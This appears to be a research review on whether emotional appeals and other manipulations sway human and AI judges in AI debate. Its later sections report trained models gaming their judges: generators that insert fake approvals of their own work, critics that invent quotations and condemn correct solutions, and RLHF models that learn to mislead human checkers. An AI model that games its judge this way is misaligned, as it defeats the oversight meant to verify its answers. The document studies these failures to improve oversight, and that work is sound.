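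The judges were easy to sway partly because they had little idea who was guilty. Even in the plain debates, only about 51% named the culprit, no better than chance. A shift of 0.37 in log-odds changes about 9% of verdicts when the sides are evenly matched, but only about 4% when the honest side would otherwise win 90% of the time. The experiment had no group that judged without a debate, so it is unclear whether debate helped.

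### Who speaks first

Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. If these figures are taken at face value, speaking order mattered much more than any of the manipulations.

This result is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues did not vary the speaking order within a story. The honest side spoke first in every debate about the necklace and a missing football player, and second in every debate about a briefcase and a trophy. The first two stories may just have been easier to judge. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about the football player and 66% about the necklace, compared with 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The six AI models did no better on the first two stories in the plain debates, which makes an order effect somewhat more plausible.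 Running each debate in both orders would show whether order or difficulty explains the gap.

An order effect of this size would be important for emotional appeals, because the debater who speaks first could upset the judge before the opponent presents any evidence.

### Did the judges notice?

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had argued in a biased way. About 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. Judges identified length most often, but only 21% did so.

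Judges who identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they were asked about bias after they voted, so they may have rejected that side for some other reason and then been quicker to call it biased.

Noticing the manipulation did not make judges more accurate. Judges who identified the side using manipulation were right 52% of the time, and the others were right 51% of the time. This makes sense because the honest side used manipulation as often as the dishonest side did, so a judge who distrusts manipulative arguments will sometimes reject a true answer.

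Experience did not clearly protect judges. Those who knew about a particular bias chose the manipulated side as often as those who did not, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Relying on physical evidence looked more promising. Judges who based their verdict mainly on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. In the necklace story, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others, several of whom had focused on the colonel's pockets. But physical evidence pointed to the culprit more clearly in some stories than in others, and judges who relied on it still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

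Judges rarely cited feelings when explaining their decisions. Of 242 people whose explanations the researchers classified, 11 relied mainly on motive, character or sympathy, and 17 relied on a hunch or gave no reason. One judge who could not decide between two hotel porters went with a gut feeling, identified with the more reserved porter's manner, and got the answer wrong. People do not always know what swayed them, so these explanations may understate the role of emotion.

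### When one side manipulates and the other does not

A shift of 8.6 points is about as large as some of the gains from debate. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. If a manipulation cost the honest side 8.6 points in every debate, accuracy would be:

70.1 − 8.6 = 61.5%

The judges would have done better to keep their original answers.

The larger gains are less vulnerable to manipulation. The table below shows the results of three experiments after subtracting 0.37 from the honest side's log-odds, as if only the dishonest side had used a manipulation. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments used different judges and questions.

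| Experiment | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy if only the dishonest side manipulates | Comparison in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 62% | 63% before the debate |
| Michael and colleagues | 84% | 78% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 84% | 78% with consultancy |

The comparison with consultancy is slightly unfair to debate, because a dishonest consultant could use the same tricks with no opponent to object. The calculation also assumes that only the dishonest side uses them. If both sides used them equally well, the effects would cancel out.

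The results of Khan and colleagues may look much better for debate than those of Liu and colleagues because the two studies varied persuasiveness differently. Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, and the honest side gained more. Liu and colleagues gave a persuasive style to one side at a time, and whichever side had it gained. These results are compatible, since a judge who is open to manipulation may still reach better verdicts when two equally skilled debaters compete.

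### Emotion remains untested

No published debate experiment appears to have made one side's case more emotional while keeping everything else the same. The detective stories would have been poor material for one, because Liu and colleagues left out stories about serious crime to avoid distressing the participants. In the story about the missing football player, for example, his worried mother had locked him in the television room.

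The closest evidence on emotion comes from Chen and colleagues, who rewrote fallacious arguments in emotional language. The rewriting made readers worse at naming the fallacy, and their accuracy at deciding whether an argument contained one fell by a relative 5.5%. These readers saw each argument without a reply. In a debate, the opponent could point out the fallacy, and a reader who had missed it might then see it.

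Debaters may already have used emotional appeals in experiments where debate helped. Carro and colleagues found that debate made their human judges more accurate, and they had instructed the debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric". Instructions like these allow an appeal to pity, but we can't tell from them how much it contributes to the verdict.

Researchers could adapt the detective experiment to measure how much of an emotional appeal's effect an opponent's reply cancels. They could rewrite one side's argument to arouse pity or fear without changing its facts, let the opponent answer the rewritten version, and ask the judges what they felt. For comparison, another group could read the same emotional argument with no reply.

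## Are AI judges swayed by emotional appeals?

Debate training needs far more judgements than people can easily supply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that human judgements are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so they may not fit the answers the model gives later in training. An AI judge can score every practice debate as soon as it ends.

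An AI judge may feel no fear or pity, but it learned from text written by people who do. That text includes accounts of trials in which jurors forgave a sympathetic defendant and reviews by readers who admired a moving speech. A model could reproduce these reactions without feeling anything, and they would matter for debate if they changed its verdict.

AI judges may also respond to cues that have little to do with emotion. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked AI judges to compare two summaries of a document, then changed the labels on the summaries but not the text. False labels and meaningless badges affected the verdicts and the reasons the judges gave. Extra length and a confident tone could also sway them, even when the two summaries were the same.

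### Emotional answers to factual questions

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six AI models choose the better of two answers to 500 mathematics and science questions. Another model then rewrote one of the answers in an emotional tone, without making it more or less correct, and the judges chose again. Between 65% and 80% of the choices stayed the same. When the judges repeated the comparison with no rewriting, at least 97% stayed the same, so chance explains very few of the changed choices.

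Emotion usually hurt the answer that contained it. Judges became less accurate when the better answer was emotional and more accurate when the worse one was. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest. But fearful language seems strange in a solution to an algebra problem, and a judge might mark the answer down for that reason alone. Emotion may hurt an answer less in a debate about medicine or war.

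Ye and colleagues also tested for "compassion fade", their term for judges changing their choice when they see which AI model supposedly wrote each answer. Despite the name, the test has nothing to do with compassion. The judges kept the same choice in 84% to 88% of cases, compared with 86% to 93% when nothing changed, so the model names had little effect.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether appeals to pity sway AI judges. They added short passages, each using one of seven persuasion techniques, to mathematics solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen AI judges graded the solutions from 0 to 5. Pity was the weakest technique. Across four of the judges and six sets of problems, it raised the average grade in only 7 of 24 combinations, and by 0.9% in those. Averaged over all 24, pity lowered the grade by about 1%. The most effective technique, an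 appeal to the judge's consistency with its own past decisions, raised the grade in 22 combinations, by an average of 3.6%.

The result for pity is hard to interpret because the passages tended to concede that the solution had weaknesses. A judge that lowered the grade may have been responding to that concession rather than to the appeal to pity.

Hwang and colleagues also ran a version closer to debate, in which one model chose between two solutions to each of 100 problems or called a tie. When they added an appeal to pity to one solution, it won 35.5% of the time instead of 36%, and the other solution won 45% instead of 41%. With the appeal to consistency instead, the first solution won 42% of the time. Excluding ties, the first solution's log-odds of winning shifted by about −0.1 with pity and +0.2 with consistency, compared with 0.37 for the manipulations that swayed human judges of detective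 stories. With only 100 problems, both shifts could easily be chance.

### Emotional political arguments

Emotion was more helpful in arguments about politics and other public issues. Chen and Eger gave 11 AI models the same comparisons they had given human readers, in which one argument was made more or less emotional. The change left the models' choices the same in 48% to 68% of cases, much like people's. For ten of the 11 models, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt.

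However, the models were poor at predicting how people would react to a particular argument. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, while random guessing among the three outcomes would score about 0.33. An AI judge may therefore be about as sensitive to emotion as a person but respond to different arguments. If so, developers cannot rely on an AI judge to identify which appeals would mislead people.

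The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. When the instructions included a sample explanation that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 and the smallest model penalised emotion more often than they rewarded it.

### Defendants who address the jury

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) studied emotional statements on a much larger scale. It introduced JuryBench, a collection of 500 invented criminal cases. In one, a woman stabbed her partner during a fight after he had sent her threats. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, created two possible defendants for each, and wrote each defendant a statement of about 15 sentences. In these statements, the defendants asked for sympathy, justified their actions, expressed remorse, or combined these.

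Twenty AI models then played jurors with political views ranging from very conservative to very liberal. They gave about 432,000 verdicts in all, with and without the statement. An expert scored the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

The statement left the severity unchanged in 68% to 86% of verdicts, depending on the model. When it did have an effect, the direction varied:

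| Model | Less severe | More severe | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | −0.55 |
| Grok-4.3 | 19% | 12% | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | +0.59 |

Average severity fell in five models and rose in 15. Across all 20, the statement made verdicts about 0.1 points harsher, a very small change on a 15-point scale. Some verdicts might also have changed if the models had simply read the same case twice.

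The simulated jurors' explanations suggest why a statement could backfire. Some treated remorse as an admission of guilt, and others found an intense or inconsistent statement less believable. In a bribery case, one juror acquitted the defendant without the statement but convicted him after reading it, writing that the defendant's charisma did not outweigh the financial evidence and his own admission. These explanations may not reflect the real causes of the verdicts, since Tapwal and colleagues found that an AI judge's stated reasons can change with irrelevant labels.

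A defendant's statement could also help for good reasons. In another case, a woman accused of concealing a murder weapon said she had been protecting her family from retaliation, and a juror changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. Her explanation may arouse sympathy, but it is also a possible legal defence.

Wu did not compare emotional statements with calm ones that made the same claims, so the changes in the table may have little to do with emotion. In a separate analysis, a modest majority of models gave lighter verdicts to defendants whose statements an expert rated as more emotionally powerful. Defendants may therefore have hurt their cases by speaking, because they admitted things, but hurt them less if they spoke movingly. This is only a correlation, and the more powerful statements may have come from defendants with better excuses.

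Statements worked better when the defendant's background matched the juror's politics, and this match mattered more than emotion or remorse. Wu scored both from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal) and multiplied the scores. A defendant likely to appeal to liberals, at +3, has a match of 12 with a juror at +4 and −12 with a juror at −4. Political matching may be less of a problem in debate, because developers would have no reason to give the judge a political identity. The experiment also included no reply from a prosecutor, which might have cancelled the statement's effect.

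### Sympathy for victims and defendants

People tend to think better of someone's character after learning that they were a victim. Liu (2026) tested five AI models for this effect in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*. Each model rated the character of a student who lent her iPad to a classmate, who returned it in one version and broke it in the other. The student behaved the same way in both, but the models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken. The average increase was 1.1 points, about twice the 0.5 points found in people. A debater could exploit this by portraying an unreliable witness as a victim.

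In earlier research, people thought less highly of an assault victim who had first consented to intimacy. Liu found no such penalty in the models, but the test had little chance of detecting one because only two models rated both versions of the victim, and both gave her the highest possible score each time.

The prestige of an expert witness's university affected the models' ratings less than people's. When the university was less prestigious, people rated a death sentence 1.5 points more likely on a ten-point scale, while the models' ratings rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. Liu collected just ten answers per version, and they varied widely. One model's damages awards in a discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

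In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that GPT-4o was less swayed by sympathy than professional judges. They gave it a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Depending on the version, the defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or publicly mocked the tribunal. This difference had little or no bearing on the legal question, which was whether a conviction required him to have directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

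When an earlier ruling supported the conviction, the federal judges upheld it 40% of the time if the defendant was sympathetic and 100% of the time if the defendant was unsympathetic. GPT-4o upheld it 100% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 96% for the unsympathetic one. The judges' percentages are very rough because only about eight judges saw each version of the case. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Tests of other AI models gave largely the same result as GPT-4o.

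This experiment is closer to debate than the others, because the judge read arguments from both the prosecution and the defence. But it tested the effect of sympathy for a person, not of emotional writing. Posner and Saran also hesitate to call GPT-4o the better judge, because it decided much like the law students in an earlier, similar experiment, and few people would want students to replace judges.

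### How AI judges do in debates

Early debate experiments with AI judges had mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped an AI judge who could not see the source text. A 2024 paper by Zachary Kenton and others, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the research to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains over consultancy when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

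Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Both became much less accurate when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. Their accuracy was steadier with two debaters, although GPT-4o's depended on whether the correct side spoke first.

Newer experiments give a better idea of when debate helps. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy tests had no critic.

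The researchers measured the judge's performance by averaging two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
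| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, debate made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. That is especially valuable in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

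Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better, so the judge had little to gain from listening to it. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

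### Checking a critique or trusting it

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In one problem, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of n connected points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total s. The program rejected a request only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. It then rejected the program, which it had accepted without a critic.

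In another problem, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table that seemed to check this case but relied on a special rule that was not in the code. The judge then confidently dismissed the objection. Elasky and colleagues say the judge treated the critic's words as testimony to reconcile with the rest of the debate, when it should have tested them against the code.

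This distinction probably matters for emotional appeals too. A judge that runs a calculation gets the same result however frightening the argument is, but one that relies on testimony has to decide whom to believe, and sympathy or remorse can affect that decision. The jurors in Wu's study had no way to check whether a defendant was really afraid. Many questions about medicine, policy or a person's motives are also hard to check, so the gains in programming and puzzles may not carry over to them.

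Elasky and colleagues found that later rebuttals almost never changed the verdict. Judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases. But in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, an extra turn helped a weaker judge. When it also read the solver's reply to the critic, it was nearly as accurate as a stronger judge that had not. A rebuttal may add little once a critic has identified a definite error, but an emotional appeal often contains no definite error, so the opponent may need another turn to explain why it should count for less.

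### Does an AI judge solve the problem?

Replacing people with AI judges seems to change the weakness more than remove it. On factual questions, emotional language lost an answer votes more often than it gained them, so a debater trained on such questions might learn to avoid it. The judges' bias against emotional language would still cause errors if the honest side had to report something alarming. For example, a debater who correctly warned that a drug was killing patients could lose to one who calmly denied it.

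On questions that are harder to check, the effect depends on the model. After hearing from the defendant, Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient and Claude Opus 4.6 was harsher. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether training encourages debaters to plead for sympathy. Human judges also differ in how they react, but in a group their differences may partly cancel out. A single AI judge would have the same tendency in every debate, so its mistakes would be systematic. A panel of different models might reduce this risk.

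Much of the evidence also comes from superseded models, including all those tested by Ye and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues, and Chen and Eger, as well as the five in Liu's study and GPT-4o in Posner and Saran's main experiment. Wu and Elasky and colleagues used more recent models, though stronger ones have appeared since. More capable models may not be harder to persuade. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-4o was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

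## Does training debaters to win teach them to manipulate the judge?

In most debate experiments, the debaters rely on skills they already have. Debate training changes the debaters by rewarding them based on the judge's verdict. An appeal that still sways judges after the opponent replies will damage training only if debaters learn to use it.

Reinforcement learning makes the arguments that score well more common. In an idealised version, each round of training multiplies the odds that a debater will use a tactic by

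e^(kΔ)

where Δ is the tactic's advantage in average reward and k is the strength of each update. Suppose that k is 1 and a debater starts by making an emotional appeal in 1% of its speeches. In the illustrative model above, the appeal raised the dishonest side's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, so Δ is 0.35. The debater would then make the appeal half the time after about 13 rounds and 99% of the time after about 26. If the appeal raised the chance of winning by only 5 points, reaching half would take longer:

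ln(99) / 0.05 ≈ 92 rounds

If a judge makes a small but systematic error, a debater can therefore learn a habit that nobody asked for. In a debate, however, the appeal's advantage, Δ, changes as the opponent learns. If the opponent gets better at exposing the appeal, Δ may shrink or disappear, and the debater will stop using it.

### Training without an opponent

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when no opponent objects. They trained models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write short programs, using automatic substitutes for human approval as rewards. A program earned the reward by passing two very simple tests, because people who check programs tend to write only a few simple tests.

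The researchers then asked 45 people to check outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The change was larger for wrong outputs:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
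|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Imitation of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | Imitation of people's general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models that Wen and colleagues studied learned to invent more convincing evidence, pick misleading quotations and keep their arguments consistent. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed the tests that people wrote. None of the tactics the paper describes was an emotional appeal. But the models trained only on a substitute for human approval, and their tactics still worked on real people. Debaters that train with an AI judge could likewise learn tactics that mislead humans.

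In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the original study's training. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model, which scored the answers, did not see the stories. Because the model being trained usually could not find the right answer, it had little to learn except how to make its answers sound right.

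Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with full stories and a newer model that was given room to reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to incomplete stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They argue that the original experiment probably exaggerates how strongly models respond to that incentive under normal conditions.

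This criticism matters less for the reward model, which judges arguments without seeing the story. That setup is fairly realistic, since in many debates the judge cannot see the source text. But withholding the story from the debaters is not realistic, because they are supposed to know more than the judge.

More recent training runs show the same pattern without the missing text. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems. An AI judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table gives the smallest model's results on new problems after 150 training steps with four of the judges.

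| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted, before | Solutions the judge accepted, after | Correct solutions, before | Correct solutions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less. But even the best of these judges accepted more of the model's solutions when the model wasn't solving more problems. The wrong solutions it accepted were fluent and almost correct. In one, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

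These models were too small to gain much from training of any kind. When Wang rewarded the smallest model for correct answers instead, its accuracy did not detectably improve either, though a slightly larger model gained about 5 points. But training with weak judges made the model far less accurate than it was at the start.

### Training debaters on stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself on questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. At each turn, the model wrote two possible speeches for its side. For each speech, the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side by the end of the debate, then trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher estimate. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained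 on human verdicts, and it saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for helping it. Training a consultant with no opponent made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while the consultant quoted about 70% fewer. Almost all (98%) of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debaters' success carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants', which suggests that the consultants had found weaknesses specific to the judge they trained with.

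This is encouraging because the debaters learned to show more evidence, when they could have learned to make baseless claims. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported assertion looks weaker beside a well-supported one. An emotional appeal without evidence might look weaker in the same way.

Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% when it read a case for each answer from consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. It was about as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. Seeing the evidence for both answers may have been enough for questions about a story, but it may be less useful against a moving anecdote that is true but unrepresentative, because somebody has to explain what the anecdote leaves out.

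The training was also fairly light, with a small model and two rounds of data collection. A debater under stronger pressure to win might find tactics that this one did not.

### Training debaters on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues applied more training pressure to a more capable model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using competition mathematics problems. The same model acted as both the generator, which wrote solutions, and the critic, which attacked them. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training. The researchers kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure how well the training was working.

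They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 incorrect ones has an MCC of 0.61. A judge that accepts 69 correct solutions and 28 incorrect ones is right 71% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.14 because it accepts almost everything.

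Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training in which the judge scored the generator's solutions without a critic. They also trained a generator directly on the correct answers to see how well it could do with a perfect reward.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Reward kept rising, while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell |
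| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

A gain of two points is small, and the researchers consider the later stability more important. Without correct answers to check against, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and may keep training long past the peak. Some of the stability could come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and devoted only half of each batch to the generator's solutions. Slower learning would be less likely to explain the higher peak.

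Without a critic, the generator learned strange ways to win, such as adding comments in which it wrote as the judge or an imaginary critic and approved of its own work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. One problem was to find the number of possible orders in which a secretary might type the letters remaining after lunch. The generator answered 128, stated several times that this was right and added "Easy win." The judge accepted the solution, but the correct answer is 704, because the last letter could arrive at any point in the afternoon or might already have been typed.

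The judge also began checking solutions less carefully, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Its parameters never changed, so the generator's text had apparently led it to settle for a superficial check. When a critic was present, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step, and the generator did not learn to imitate the judge.

### What the critics learned

Some of the critics' objections were good. In one debate, the critic noticed that the generator had claimed a minimum value that no set of positive numbers could reach, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. But critics also quibbled over wording, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training, they often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did.

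The researchers had told most of the critics to be honest brokers and confirm correct solutions. After training, these critics behaved just like the ones told to find the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic's reward depended only on the judge rejecting the solution, so training overrode the instruction. Telling debaters to avoid misleading emotional appeals would probably fail too if those appeals won debates.

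Training could also override an instruction to be dishonest. When the researchers told the generator to give convincing wrong answers, it gradually began solving the problems correctly instead, presumably because this was an easier way to win. But when a critic with a similar instruction was paired with a weakened judge, it kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge continued to accept them.

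Critics with no word limit wrote at such length that they won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left critics less space to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The judge already had instructions to ignore persuasive language.

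The worst behaviour appeared when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and kept its response under 50 words. Critics then made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. When the generator was allowed to reply, it too used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. The extra turn still helped the judge, as described earlier, so it seems to have supplied useful information as well.

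Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth also proved hard. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for helping the judge reach the correct verdict, whether or not the solution was right. The critic improved only slowly, even though it quickly learned to identify correct solutions when the researchers rewarded it for that alone. Perhaps the judge was too hard to persuade, or its verdicts were too erratic. Either way, being able to identify the right answer was not enough for the honest side to argue for it effectively.

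### Harsher critics and better answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, and their critics went further, learning to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained a mistake. In longer debates, some critics first agreed that the solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The generator's solutions still improved, and with a weak judge they improved more than without a critic. Kenton and colleagues describe the result as rising accuracy alongside worsening reward hacking.

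Several differences could explain why the judge held up better for Kenton and colleagues. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model had largely mastered, and limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Their main judge was a small Llama model. A stronger judge also began to reject correct solutions, but more gradually. Their critics could write several hundred words, while Kenton and colleagues limited theirs to 150. Speaking order is a less likely explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, and Wells and colleagues reported only one run of each version.

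Answers can improve while the judge gets worse because the generator learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, but only 40% and 10% after the critic learns to condemn everything. The judge now makes many more mistakes, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as an incorrect one, so the generator still has an incentive to be right.

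Kenton and colleagues accept dishonest critics because only the generator's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, though they found the critic's arguments disappointingly crude.

Emotional appeals may fit this defence less well than shouting does. A critic can call any solution catastrophic, which hurts right and wrong solutions equally. Appeals to fear and pity depend more on what the answer says. If the correct answer is that a treatment does not work, a critic can describe the patients who will lose hope, but it cannot make the same appeal against a false and comforting answer. If the judge then accepts 30% of correct but distressing answers and 50% of incorrect but comforting ones, training will teach the generator to comfort people, and its final answers would be wrong even after developers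 discard the critic.

### Questions of value

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on moral or emotional questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied such questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, but did not train the debaters. They asked four AI models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They kept 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated before a weaker AI judge.

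Before some debates, researchers described the judge to a model and let it choose which side to defend. They wrote each description to clash with the model's belief. In one case, a model that put duty ahead of revenge read that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely changed sides when they knew nothing about the judge. They were therefore willing to please the judge before any debate training, and rewarding them for winning would probably make them more so. A debater that can work out which side a vindictive judge prefers may also work out how to make that judge angry.

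All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs, since AI models learn from similar text. The judge chose the same side in about 84% of repeated debates on a question, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. A model that argued for its own belief may often have been defending a view the judge already held.

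When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it usually preferred the ones that went against the debater's own beliefs. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. The less successful side therefore often had the better argument. Debate training would reward the winning side, so it could teach models to match the judge's opinions at the expense of argument quality.

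Training on other kinds of persuasion gives more cause for concern. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes models trained to compete for the approval of simulated audiences, in tasks such as selling products and attracting attention on social media. Small gains in success came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. A debate opponent might discourage some of this by raising objections in front of the judge, whereas a salesperson does not usually have to answer a rival's objections in front of the customer.

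*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used competition to improve debaters' instructions rather than the models. In one example, the starting instructions variously told debaters to lie, invent data, manipulate, claim that everyone agreed or exaggerate their qualifications. The instruction to invent data scored worst with the AI judge. After five rounds of selection, one of the highest-scoring instructions was a longer version of the one to exaggerate qualifications, which told the debater to begin by establishing its expertise.

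### Would training discover emotional appeals?

The experiments with critics used mathematics, which gives a debater few opportunities to arouse pity or fear, so they don't show whether debaters would use emotion to manipulate judges in other subjects. The critics' alarming language comes closest to an emotional appeal. Calling a flaw "catastrophic" sounds frightening, but it also signals that the critic is certain, and an AI judge may respond to the certainty. Rewriting the critiques in calm language and running the judge again would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the objections, but it wouldn't show whether the wording worked through fear or confidence.

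Manipulation could be easier in other subjects. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to have more trouble recognising persuasive or flattering arguments when no calculation can settle the question.

A tactic could also spread beyond the questions where it first worked. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the generator's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while the mathematics differs from problem to problem. Even a few emotional questions in a large training set might therefore teach a debater an appeal that it then uses in many other debates.

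## Can judges be warned, trained or combined to resist emotional appeals?

Debate training teaches AI debaters to make misleading emotional appeals only if judges reward them, so one way to prevent this is to make judges harder to sway. Developers could warn judges about emotional appeals, teach them to recognise manipulation, give them a checklist, or replace a single judge with a panel. Courts have long relied on warnings and panels, so much of the evidence comes from research on juries.

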